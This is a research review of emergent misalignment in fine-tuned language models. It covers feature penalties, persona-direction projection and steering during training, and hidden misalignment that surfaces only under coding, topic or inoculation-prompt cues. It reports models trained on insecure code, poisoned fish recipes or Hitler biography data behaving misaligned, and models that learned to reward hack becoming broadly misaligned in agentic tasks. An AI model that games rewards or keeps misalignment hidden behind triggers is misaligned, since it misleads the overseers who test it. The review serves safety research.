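The partial result in the second row confirms that a large change during fine-tuning does not reliably identify what causes misbehavior. Blocking more latents lowered misalignment further, with a sharp drop at about 13. The three latents added just before that drop did little when the researchers blocked them alone, so the effect depends on blocking enough of the set. The 13 latents may represent fewer than 13 distinct directions, because several latents can point in similar directions.

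Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared their penalty with four other methods: inoculation prompting, preventative steering, steering the finished model, and a penalty on any change in the model's output probabilities. For the same loss of the trained behavior, their penalty reduced misalignment the most. An independent comparison would be more convincing, since they were testing their own method.

### The return of misalignment under longer training

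These results come from a single pass through the training data. With further passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. After two passes at λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned, not far below the 40% after one pass of ordinary training. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so misalignment did not return simply because the blocked latents became active again.

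One possible explanation is that the latents changed meaning as training altered the model, so the penalty applied to the wrong features. The SAE still reconstructed the layer 20 activations accurately, but this is only indirect evidence against that explanation, because an SAE can reconstruct an activation well even if one of its latents now plays a different role.

Another possibility is that layers 21 to 32, which the penalty doesn't reach, learned to produce misaligned answers by themselves. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested this by training only layers 1 to 20. Misalignment still returned, so its return doesn't require changes in the later layers.

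A second experiment tested whether the later layers could cause the misalignment on their own. For every token the relapsed model generated, the researchers replaced the activation at layer 20 with the one the original model computed for the same text, and kept the retrained weights in layers 21 to 32. Misaligned answers fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals, so the signal for misalignment must already be present at layer 20. Because the experiment replaced the whole activation, it can't show which directions carry the signal.

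Ustaomeroglu and Qu favor the remaining explanation, that the earlier layers learned to represent the same thing through features outside the blocked set. They repeated their search on the relapsed model and found 20 latents that could still induce and repair misalignment, with an average combined effect of 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original set. When they blocked 100 latents drawn from both searches, misalignment stayed lower throughout longer training.

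This argument has a gap because the penalty covers only the tokens of the training answers, which are all about finance. The penalty could stay near zero while the blocked latents became more active on other kinds of prompt. The repeated search is some evidence against this, since it used general prompts and Ustaomeroglu and Qu describe the latents it found as new. Measuring the original 20 latents on the evaluation prompts would show whether they became more active.

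For the selector hypothesis, the return of misalignment has two possible explanations. Training may have built a different route to the same behavior, or the 20 latents may have only partly described a single character variable, since an SAE often splits one concept among many similar latents. Blocking a whole subspace would help distinguish these explanations because it also blocks any unlisted feature that lies inside it.

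### Deleting the persona while the model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes unwanted directions from a model's activations during training. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Casademunt and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. The researchers find candidate directions with principal component analysis or an SAE and interpret them to choose which to remove. They project out the chosen directions throughout fine-tuning, then evaluate the model without the projection. When models were fine-tuned on insecure code, the method reduced emergent misalignment roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. Nadaf points out that developers must first train a misaligned model on bad data, because the directions come from a contrast with that model.

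The projection is ordinary ablation applied during training, and it affects learning in two ways. It removes anything along the unwanted directions before the activations reach later layers. The gradient also passes back through the projection, so earlier layers get no signal to write more or less along those directions. A penalty, by comparison, allows some movement along them if the gain in accuracy is large enough.

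Drake and Eberstadt projected out a single persona direction in Qwen2.5-32B while fine-tuning it on insecure code with LoRA. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, while projecting out a random direction left the rate at 4.4%. The model still wrote insecure code at about the same rate, 8.0% compared with 10.4% for the random control. They did one training run per condition.

Nadaf's result is the most complete prevention in this group of experiments. Nadaf took the persona subspace from the run-time ablation and projected it out at the same three layers while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice:

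| Condition during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| No projection | 27.7% |
| Random subspace projected out | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace projected out | 0.0% |

The last figure covers 2,100 answers from three training runs, on 83 groups of questions. The average alignment score rose by 59 points, and coherence rose from 86 to 96. Nadaf also reports that misalignment did not return during a second pass through the data.

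Projecting the same subspace out of the model after fine-tuning removed only about a third of the misalignment, so the persona directions seem to matter more for acquiring the disposition than for expressing it. This may be because many weights adapt to the shifted activations during unrestricted training, and deleting the shift at three layers afterward doesn't undo those adaptations.

But the random control is weaker than it looks in the table. A random subspace of four directions holds on average only about 0.08% of an activation's squared length. The persona directions may hold far more, so removing them could disturb training more for that reason alone. Nadaf did not run a control that matched how much the model uses the deleted directions. The projection might also have damaged the Assistant, because the persona subspace overlaps with the Assistant direction. To test this, Nadaf removed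 the Assistant direction from the persona subspace and repeated the experiment, and the misalignment rate was again 0.0%.

The projected model also stopped giving the risky financial advice it was trained to give, so the projection may have blocked the model from learning that behavior at all, as well as from spreading it to other subjects. This makes the comparison with BLOCK-EM less informative, because a model that has not learned the bad behavior is less likely to develop another way of producing it during a second pass.

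### The same projection on the weight changes

Nadaf also applied the projection to the weight updates. At each training step, Nadaf removed the part of the gradient that would have changed how the writing matrices write along the persona directions, but left the activations unrestricted. The misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the filter. The model learned its financial task nearly as well as usual.

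The two results are compatible if training produces the persona indirectly. A matrix can write along an unrelated direction that later layers convert into the persona direction, as in the earlier two-coordinate example. Filtering the persona direction out of that matrix's writes doesn't prevent this, but projecting it out of the activations does, because that removes the persona component whichever weights produced it.

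In a third variation, Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient that lay along the persona directions. Misalignment reached 11.5%, and the model learned its narrow task only partly. Training can therefore produce misalignment by writing directly along the persona directions, but it can also do so without writing along them.

Besides applying the projection in different places, these experiments train different matrices. The activation experiments trained seven kinds in each layer, while the gradient experiments trained only the two that write into the residual stream. Nadaf therefore compares each with its own control.

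Restricting the weights in a better-chosen set of directions had a small effect. When Nadaf kept a fine-tune from writing into the eight-direction write core, the margin between misaligned and aligned answers fell by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for a random set of directions. The judged misalignment rate fell from 22.6% to 20.9%, with about 700 answers per condition. If this estimate is accurate, a developer would hardly notice the difference. Of Nadaf's restrictions, only projecting activations prevented misalignment.

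### Steering toward and away from the persona

Researchers subtract a persona vector to reduce misaligned behavior in a finished model, but in preventative steering they add the vector during training. Drake and Eberstadt describe the aim as canceling the training data's pressure on the model to acquire the trait. If the added vector already produces the trait, training doesn't need to change the weights to produce it. The researchers remove the vector after training, and the trait should disappear with it.

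Drake and Eberstadt tested what happens when the sign is wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice with full fine-tuning and steered its activations away from the persona direction throughout. This doubled the misalignment:

| Steering during training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% on average over three runs |
| Away from the persona direction | 49.7% on average over three runs |
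| Along a random direction of the same length | 15.5% to 19.4% |

The rate increased by 23 to 27 percentage points in every run, and in one run half the dose gave an intermediate rate of 37.8%. No random control had a higher rate than the corresponding unsteered run. The increase is therefore specific to the persona direction, and is hard to explain unless training on this data moves the model along that direction.

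Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that training compensates for the subtraction. An invented example shows how. Let w be the push along the persona direction that the weights learn, and s the push that the researchers add from outside. Suppose that the bad advice fits best when the two add up to 3:

loss = (w + s − 3)²

The weights start at w = 0, and training lowers the loss as far as it can.

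| Intervention during training | Push that the weights learn |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Add 3 (preventative steering) | 0 |
| Subtract 3 | 6 |
| Penalize the push by adding 9w² to the loss | 0.3 |
| Project out the direction | 0, because changing w no longer affects the loss |

When the researchers subtract 3, the weights must learn to add 6 to fit the data, and they still add 6 after the steering stops. Projection does not have this effect because it sets the component to zero no matter how much the weights add. Nadaf makes the same distinction and concludes that we should not expect the two operations to agree.

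The example also shows why misalignment can return under a penalty. Suppose a second feature, outside the blocked set, can contribute a push r in the same direction, so that the loss depends on w + r + s − 3. Under the penalty, the best solution is w = 0 and r = 3. Under projection, if only w's direction is deleted, the model again fits the data best by using the second feature. Preventative steering is the only intervention in the table that leaves no error for the second feature to correct, because the added vector already brings the loss to zero.

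Real training is less tidy than the example. Preventative steering did worse than the BLOCK-EM penalty in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's comparison. One likely reason is that a vector that supplies the whole bad character can also leave the model with little need to learn the narrow behavior the researchers wanted to keep. Nadaf cites an earlier penalty on movement along a trait direction, which failed because training re-created the trait along other directions, as the two-feature version of the example predicts.

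The compensation account would also explain why Drake and Eberstadt failed to install the persona by steering a model toward it while training on code. Steering toward the persona produced no more misalignment than steering in a random direction, as expected if weights learn less of whatever the researchers supply. If the account is right, this result is not evidence against the persona's role. The result can't confirm the account either, because a 7-billion-parameter model shows little misalignment after training on code in any case.

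Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the persona direction works when the harm in the training data is hidden, as with insecure code, but can backfire when it is open, as with bad medical advice. Their experiments don't isolate that difference, because the successful one used projection, LoRA and a 32B model, while the failed one used subtraction, full fine-tuning and a 7B model. Nadaf's projection prevented misalignment from risky financial advice, which is also openly harmful, so the difference between projection and subtraction is the simpler explanation, at least for LoRA. Projecting the direction out during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice would test this explanation.

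### When fine-tuning uses the persona

Blocking a persona feature can only help if training would otherwise have used it. Drake and Eberstadt found that Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA training on insecure code and 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning, a difference that held up over four training runs.

In a separate series of LoRA fine-tunes, the misalignment rate fell as rank increased, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. The models' tendency to write insecure code rose unevenly over the same range, from 1.4% to 5.4%. The cosine similarity between the overall shift in activations and the persona direction also fell, from 0.17 at rank 1 to 0.05 at rank 64, and it was −0.10 under full fine-tuning.

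Drake and Eberstadt explain this as a shortcut. A low-rank update can change the model only in a few ways, and strengthening an existing persona that would write insecure code is an easy way to fit the data. Full fine-tuning can learn the coding habit directly, which makes the persona unnecessary. To test this, they measured how the training loss changes as the activations move toward the persona. At the start of training on insecure code, the slope was −0.52, so a small move toward the persona lowered the loss. For a random direction, the slope was about zero. After full fine-tuning, the slope toward the persona was −0.004, so moving toward it had almost no effect on the loss.

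However, the slope for secure code at the start was −0.37. Most of the initial gain from moving toward the persona is therefore unrelated to security holes, and only the remaining 0.15 could reflect bad character.

Drake and Eberstadt tested checkpoints during full fine-tuning and found no early phase in which the model adopted the persona before dropping it. Misalignment never exceeded 0.75%, even at step 11, when only 159 of 800 answers were code and the others could have revealed the persona in prose.

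Full fine-tuning on openly bad advice did misalign the 32B models, so capacity doesn't always prevent it. Drake and Eberstadt compared four datasets, using an independent rating of how openly harmful each one was and the size of the loss slope at the end of training:

| Training data | Rated openness of harm | Size of slope after training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
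| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7% |

How openly harmful a dataset is doesn't predict misalignment, since the most openly harmful one gave the second-lowest rate. The slope ranks all four datasets correctly, but a random ordering would do so one time in 24, and each figure comes from a single training run per model. The slope is computed from the finished model, so a developer would have to complete the risky training before using it as a warning. On the 7B model, the slope was small after medical training, even though that training caused about as much misalignment as it did at 32B.

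From these results, Drake and Eberstadt propose that whether training misaligns a model depends on how much freedom the training method has to learn the task separately and how far the model's natural solution to the task is from broad misalignment. For Qwen2.5-32B, the natural solution for insecure code is far from broad misalignment, so only a restricted method like low-rank LoRA uses the persona. The solution for bad medical advice is close, so even full fine-tuning produces broad misalignment.

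For the selector hypothesis, this would mean that training can work by changing a character variable, but can also teach a model a bad habit without changing it. How much the persona contributes to misalignment would then depend on the task, the method and the model. Model size also seems to matter, because LoRA training on insecure code produced at most about 2% misaligned answers at every rank in the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5.

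GPT-4o is a counterexample, since full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign it. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code lies closer to broad misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen. They can't measure that distance because GPT-4o's weights are not public, and without the measurement their explanation would fit either outcome. A developer fine-tuning a new model therefore can't assume that full fine-tuning will be the safer method.

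## Testing repaired models for hidden misalignment

A repaired model can pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the data that corrupted it. Researchers call this conditional misalignment.

Most of the repairs tested this way change the training data or the prompts rather than ablating a persona direction. The tests show how misleading a clean score can be, but not whether an ablated model can also have misalignment that a clean score misses. The only experiment here that combines a feature edit with a cue is a small one by Nadaf.

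### Retraining on good examples

Wang and colleagues returned misaligned GPT-4o almost to normal by training it on secure code. Correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, worked nearly as well. After 35 training steps it left a misalignment score of 0.5%, compared with 0.1% for secure code. The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place, 200 in another and "a few hundred" in the abstract. All are far fewer than the 6,000 examples of insecure code that caused the misalignment.

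On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehavior declined, but some had not returned to the original model's level after 180 steps. The model retrained on secure code wrote insecure code less often than the one retrained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples on the original subject reverse the corruption more fully than good examples on another subject, which mainly stop it from spreading. If so, a model repaired with unrelated data should be most likely to fail on prompts that look like code.

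Dubiński and colleagues tested such prompts on versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful chat. They asked the eight standard questions both plainly and with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. A judge model discarded answers that were substantial code, so the remaining answers were mostly prose wrapped in a little code.

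After 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 0.41% of its answers under the coding cue were misaligned, about ten times the rate. The original GPT-4o gave none. The factor of ten is uncertain because it compares roughly ten misaligned answers with one, in 2,400 answers per condition (three training runs with 800 answers each). The effect is probably real, because other coding cues also raised the rate, and the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, in the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 and with a second set of benign data.

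But the remaining 0.41% is small. Dubiński and colleagues cite an earlier finding that GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 65% of the time when prompts evoked code and 20% of the time otherwise. Even allowing for the different cue, the chat examples must have removed most of the conditional misalignment too. The experiment also doesn't test the more thorough repair in Wang and colleagues' comparison, because the retraining used chat instead of secure code.

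### Diluting the bad examples

In practice, training data usually mixes bad examples with good ones. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad data in a training set of 6,000 examples and saw misalignment once it reached 75% for insecure code and 25% for subtly wrong health advice. Models trained on smaller shares looked safe on their general prompts.

Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with chat examples and found that the mixture mostly hid the misalignment. With up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o stayed below 0.4% on the plain questions and GPT-4.1 below 2.1%. The coding cue changed this completely:

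| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o under the cue | GPT-4.1 under the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's misalignment rate under the cue by less than 3 percentage points. Some misalignment remained under the cue even at 5%.

The order of the training data seems to matter more than the proportion of bad examples. In the retraining experiment, GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 insecure examples followed by 10,000 good ones, so 37.5% of the data was bad, and it ended at 0.41% under the cue. A mixture with only 20% bad data left it at 22.3%. This is likely because the insecure examples in a mixture keep rewarding bad behavior in code while the chat examples reward good behavior elsewhere. The model can earn both rewards by learning which character to use in each context. In the selector formula,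 training changes the function g(x), which sets c from the prompt, without changing its value on ordinary questions. When the good examples come last, training no longer rewards the bad behavior. Wang and colleagues similarly advise developers to check the data used near the end of training most carefully.

The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves in baked cod, and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the plain versions of three standard questions. Misaligned answers rose to 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the user was planning a seafood dinner with historical figures. These rates are imprecise because they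 rest on 100 answers per question, but a real user with no thought of poison might write these prompts.

This model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Openly misaligned models do much worse on it, so a developer using it as a second check would have seen nothing wrong. GPT-4.1's misalignment was easier to detect, because with only 10% poisonous recipes it already gave misaligned answers to some questions unrelated to the sea.

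Averages over the eight questions hide some irregular behavior. When the user offers to grant the model one wish, GPT-4o's misalignment under the coding cue sometimes fell as the share of insecure code rose. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares to check that the pattern was not noise. A developer who tests only one question or one mixture could therefore get the trend wrong.

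These results may explain why GPT-4o's toxic persona latent rose with only 5% bad data while the misalignment score was still 0%. The model may have been misaligned only when given a cue. But the two teams used different good data in their mixtures, and nobody has measured the latent and the effect of cues in the same model.

### Insecure code for a class

The teaching version of the insecure code data, in which the user asks for flawed code for a class, originally seemed harmless. Dubiński and colleagues retested it by wrapping each standard question in a request for class materials. They included a statement that the answer will not intentionally contain errors, so the wrapper doesn't invite bad content. Seven GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 7.1% of their answers to the wrapped questions were misaligned. Models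 trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to either.

GPT-4o did not show the effect. Its rate was 0.3% with the wrapper and 0.4% with a different cue, which put the question in a web programming template.

GPT-4.1's result is hard to reconcile with the simplest inference account, in which a teacher's request fully explains the security holes and the probability of a malicious author never changes. Either GPT-4.1 discounts the excuse, or it learns a habit of giving bad answers to requests about classes. In a repeat of the experiment, most of the misalignment came from three of the eight questions: what the model thinks of women and men (30.4%), what it would wish for (16.5%), and what it would do as ruler of the world (14.4%). Writing flawed code for a teacher does not explain hostile views about women, so the model seems to have linked the class setting to something broader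 than code.

### Inoculation prompting on standard questions and under cues

Inoculation prompting, which adds a training instruction that makes the bad behavior expected, works well on standard questions. When Drake and Eberstadt used it while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 0.0%, a larger drop than they got by projecting out the persona direction during training. None of their eight questions refers to code, though, so the 0.0% applies only to prompts without a coding cue.

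Nadaf found a matching effect in the first training step. A framing that made the bad behavior unsurprising reduced how strongly that step pushed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct toward misaligned answers. Scrambled text of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. Nadaf did not complete a full training run with this framing, and the first step poorly predicts how the finished model will behave.

The weakness appears when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every example. This reduced misalignment on the standard questions, but telling the model that it writes insecure code brought it back. Dubiński and colleagues extended this work by training eight GPT-4.1 models with the same system prompt. They found that harmless prompts could also bring back misalignment, including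 one that calls the model a "maximally truth-seeking AI". An instruction to speak bluntly and not worry about offending people had an especially large effect. Depending on the prompt, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers up to 31% of the time. The harmless prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code.

One possible reason is that the inoculated models' training data contained bad behavior only after a short description of the assistant's character. Another short description, even a flattering one, looks more like that data than an empty system prompt does.

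Another experiment trained GPT-4.1 models on 90 questions whose answers match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The biographical answers follow a distinctive format, and when a question used that format, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten more models with an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without the prompt, seven of them called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With the prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%, far above the rate for models trained without inoculation. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the name back at substantial rates.

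The results vary widely between training runs. Under the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some inoculated models never called themselves Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. The results under this prompt are weak evidence against inoculation, because the prompt also raised the rate in models without inoculation, from 31% to 69%.

The wording of the inoculation prompt also matters. With a more specific prompt, about answering as a well-known person of the 20th century might have, the name never appeared in tests without a system prompt. It returned only when the test prompt was very close to the original. However, misaligned answers to the standard questions rose from 2% to as much as 13% under some prompts, including some that did not bring back the name. A developer who tests only for a known symptom could therefore miss others.

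Dubiński and colleagues also describe a small study by Bejjani (2026) on a Llama model with about one billion parameters. The inoculation prompts that best prevented misalignment also triggered it most strongly when Bejjani reused them at test time. This suggests that inoculation largely ties the bad behavior to a context instead of preventing the model from learning it.

### Training on a model's own answers

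In the experiments with insecure code, another model had written the bad answers. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, which is called on-policy training. Dubiński and colleagues expected this to make inoculation safer, because a prompt that already gets the model to produce the bad answers should be enough to explain them.

In one test, an inoculation prompt told the model to give wrong answers to trivia questions, and the training data consisted of confident falsehoods, such as Mars being the 47th planet from the Sun. Some models were trained on their own falsehoods and others on those of a different model. Similar tests repeated the experiment with the teaching version of the insecure code data and tried bad security advice for a training class. The table gives the share of misaligned answers when the test prompt matched the training instruction or closely resembled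 it.

| Model | Training data | Another model's answers | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | False trivia | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | False trivia | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | False trivia | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | False trivia, stricter filter on answers | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code for a class | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Bad security advice for a class | 11.6% | 0.0% |
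| Qwen3-32B | Bad security advice for a class | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Using a model's own answers helped in most cases, but for Qwen3-32B the benefit on trivia depended on which answers the researchers had filtered out. To see why, they collected falsehoods from five models and sorted them by their probability under the model being trained. Under the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment rose from 0.2% with the most likely group of answers to 8.7% with the second least likely group, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 2.7% to 15.8%.

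A simple explanation is that training changes a model little when the examples are what it would have written anyway. This depends on the inoculation prompt, because without that framing even the model that wrote the answers would be unlikely to write them. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 28.7% of the plain questions after training on its own insecure code without the class framing, and to 76.8% after training on its own bad security advice with no framing. The second figure is higher than the 56.3% it reached with another model's advice.

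Including reasoning in the training data may also help. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on false trivia answers that Qwen3-32B had written after reasoning step by step. When the training data included the reasoning, which might say that the user wants a wrong answer, DeepSeek gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time under the inoculation prompt. With the reasoning removed, the rate was 6.3%. They compare both rates with 18.4% in the earlier trivia experiment, but that experiment used answers of at most eight words, while this one used answers of at least twenty. The difference between 6.3% and 3.1% is therefore a better estimate of the reasoning's effect.

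The same treatment did not reduce misalignment in Qwen3-32B, which gave misaligned answers 17.0% of the time after training with DeepSeek's reasoning and 15% to 16% of the time without it. The paper's main text describes this as a weaker form of the same effect, but the appendix containing the figures reports no reduction.

### Safety training after reward hacking

The most realistic evidence comes from Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned to reward hack, or earn high reward by cheating instead of doing the task. The models became misaligned more broadly, according to Dubiński and colleagues' account of the study.

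MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models ordinary safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts. Misalignment fell to zero on tests that looked like chat, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task instead of answering a question. The researchers call this context-dependent misalignment.

The surviving share is far larger than the 0.41% that remained in GPT-4o after benign retraining, although the first figure is a share of the original misalignment and the second is a rate of misaligned answers. The trigger is also more worrying because it is a kind of work that people increasingly give to these models, rather than odd formatting or an unusual system prompt. A likely reason the misalignment survived is that the safety training covered chat, while the cheating had taken place in tasks more like the agentic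 tests.

Inoculation worked better. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic had begun to use it in training Claude. Their tests included agentic tasks, so the reduction isn't limited to chat. But they tested the models without the inoculation prompt, and in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments the failures appeared mainly when that prompt or something resembling it was present. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead rewrote the prompts afterward and fine-tuned on the result, this did not prevent misalignment, especially on the agentic tests, which matches the results with other models' answers.

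Dubiński and colleagues suggest several reasons why inoculation did better in Anthropic's setting. The models there learned from their own answers and reasoned before answering, and cheating on a task may be less closely associated with evil than writing insecure code or speaking as Hitler. To support the last reason, they cite the ordering of their own results, which were near 100% for Hitler's name, up to 31% for insecure code and 11.6% for false trivia. This is weak support, because the first figure is the share of answers giving the name while the other two are shares of misaligned answers, and only the false-trivia model was trained on its own answers. None of their experiments used reinforcement learning.

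### The edited model under a trigger prompt

Nadaf reused the edited model from the injection test, but put a framing like those used for inoculation in the prompt instead of adding anything to the activations. Nadaf again measured the margin between fixed misaligned and aligned answers.

The margin rose above the edited model's own baseline. Nadaf interprets this as a sign that the disposition now depends on context and has not disappeared. The paper's main text states that the margin passed the 4-nat threshold from the injection test, but its appendix lists the threshold as not reached.

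Even a rise above the threshold would be weak evidence of hidden misalignment. Nadaf lists no result for the unedited model under the same prompt, and a framing that makes bad behavior unsurprising should make misaligned answers more likely in almost any model. The edited model had also never had any bad training, so it had no acquired misalignment to hide. No answers were sampled, so we can't tell whether the model would have misbehaved.

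A better test would start from a model that misbehaves under a known cue, such as Qwen3-32B after inoculated training on false trivia. Under the training prompt, it gave misaligned answers about 15% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the original model. Qwen3-32B's weights are also public. Researchers could compute a persona direction from the model's misaligned answers under the cue, ablate it, and ask the questions again with the cue in place. As a control, they could ablate a random direction.

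If the selector hypothesis is right, this ablation should work. Under a cue, the models gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views on many unrelated topics, as ordinary emergently misaligned models do, so the cue plausibly sets the same character variable. But Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) in which broad and narrow misalignment had different directions, and they suggest that conditional and unconditional misalignment might be separable too. If so, ablating a direction computed from answers to the standard questions could remove the misaligned answers to those questions but leave the misaligned response to the cue.

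### What a clean result would need

Finding no misbehavior in a small sample of answers is weak evidence that a model never misbehaves. The retrained GPT-4o misbehaved under a cue 0.41% of the time. At that rate, a test of 100 independent answers would find no misbehavior about two times out of three, and a test of 800 would find none about 4% of the time.

Misalignment is harder to detect when the cue that triggers it is rare. Suppose that one prompt in 200 contains a cue and that the model gives a misaligned answer to 22% of those prompts, for an overall rate of 0.11%. A test on 800 randomly chosen prompts would turn up no misaligned answers about 41% of the time, yet a service that answers a million prompts a day would give about 1,100 misaligned answers. The eight standard questions are not a random sample of what users ask, so a tester who relies on them could miss the misalignment no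 matter how many answers they collect.

Developers who know what the bad data was can build cues from it. The results above suggest trying its format, its subject, any excuse it contained, the inoculation prompt, paraphrases of that prompt, and its opposite. Every cue needs controls, because some prompts make any model behave worse. The original model and a model trained on good data of the same form should both show almost no misalignment under the cue. Comparing the repaired model with an unrepaired one under the same cue would show how much the repair achieved. Training runs differ so much that one model passing these tests doesn't show that its training recipe is reliable, though a developer who plans to release only that model can concentrate on testing it.

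Testing is harder when the developer doesn't know that the data was bad, or which part of it was. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone could guess the right cues or search through all the possible ones. They suggest making the standard tests as broad as possible, although it is unclear whether that would reliably catch an unknown trigger. They also point to SURF, a tool by Murray and colleagues that uses the structure of the post-training data to look for unintended behavior. With Dubiński and colleagues' own recipes, for example, a tool that detected that all the fish dishes came from one batch of examples would suggest fish as a cue to try.

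Another approach is to look for traces inside the model. The toxic persona latent also rose in Wang and colleagues' model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, even though the model scored 0% for misalignment. This check doesn't require guessing the cue, but it can only raise suspicion. A model could have normal activations on ordinary prompts and change character only when the cue appears, and the check would miss this too.

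Retraining the repaired model and the original on a little bad data also requires no guessing, but the results can mislead. Nadaf cites Rao and colleagues (2026), who examined models that seemed immune to further corruption after a repair. The immunity disappeared once the safe answers used for the repair were matched in length, so the test has to control for differences in the data that are unrelated to character.

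## Whether the ability to deceive survives the removal

Cues and retraining can reveal that a repair removed too little, but a repair can also remove too much. In the selector formula, the character variable c determines how a model uses its capabilities K, so an intervention that acts only on c should leave K unchanged. For deception, K includes knowing the truth, predicting what a listener will believe, and composing a coherent false story. A model needs the same skills to write a con man in a novel or recognize a scam email.

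### Portraying a liar and being one

A model can portray a liar when a user asks for one, treating the words as a character's, without being disposed to lie. It has that disposition when it misleads users who want the truth. A repaired model that can still write a persuasive con man keeps most of the abilities it would need to deceive users, so a little bad training might restore the disposition. But the original model could also write con men before it was corrupted. Removal is judged against that original model, so a fully repaired model can keep this ability.

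A model that lost the ability to deceive might write unconvincing villains. It might also miss lies in the text it reads, because models seem to use some of the same features for reading and writing. Nadaf, for example, changed what a model wrote by adding directions extracted while the model was reading. Deleting a deception feature that serves both purposes could therefore make a model worse at screening messages for fraud.

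### The financial habit under projection

When Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the activations during fine-tuning, both the broad misalignment and the risky financial advice disappeared. Narrow adherence, Nadaf's measure of the advice, fell from 0.902 to 0.000, far more than the 0.05 drop allowed by the limit set before the run.

Part of this fall follows from how Nadaf defined the measure. It uses the same alignment score as the misalignment rate, and a coherent answer about finance counts as adherence if it scores below 50. Adherence therefore falls when scores rise from below 50 to above it, whatever caused the rise. In the experiment the average score rose by 59 points.

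The control, a model that Nadaf fine-tuned on good medical advice, has the same weakness. Its adherence stayed at 1.000 under the projection, but adherence for this model means a score of 50 or more, so a general rise in scores would also produce this result. The number of answers included in the calculation also differed more than threefold between the ordinary and the projected model.

The zero is still informative, because the judge would have given low scores to reckless investment advice if the projected model had kept giving it. But it measures whether the model tends to give such advice, not whether it can. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct could presumably write reckless financial advice on request before any fine-tuning, and Nadaf did not check whether the projected model still could. The result shows that the projection did not separate the narrow habit from the broad one. Nadaf suggests that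 being a reckless adviser on one subject may itself be part of the disposition, in which case no intervention on the persona could remove one habit and keep the other.

### Depicting a bad character on request

Nadaf came closer to measuring an ability in the experiment that kept a fine-tune from writing into the write core, the eight weight directions shared by three misaligned models. The test has 120 prompts that call for villain dialogue, explanations of malware, or critiques of code. Each prompt has a competent in-character reply and a refusal of similar length, and the margin is the log-probability of the in-character reply minus that of the refusal.

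The average margin was 9.31 nats after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.50 after fine-tuning with the constraint. Applying the same constraint to a random set of eight directions gave a margin of 9.56, so the drop came from constraining this particular structure. The judge's average coherence score was 86.3 without the constraint and 86.9 with it, so general fluency did not decline.

Nadaf had decided beforehand that the constraint should lower the margin for misaligned answers by more than it lowered this one. Instead, it lowered the first by 0.54 nats and the second by 5.81, about ten times as much. The comparison is crude because the two sets of prompts start from very different levels, but the constraint also hardly changed the judged misalignment rate.

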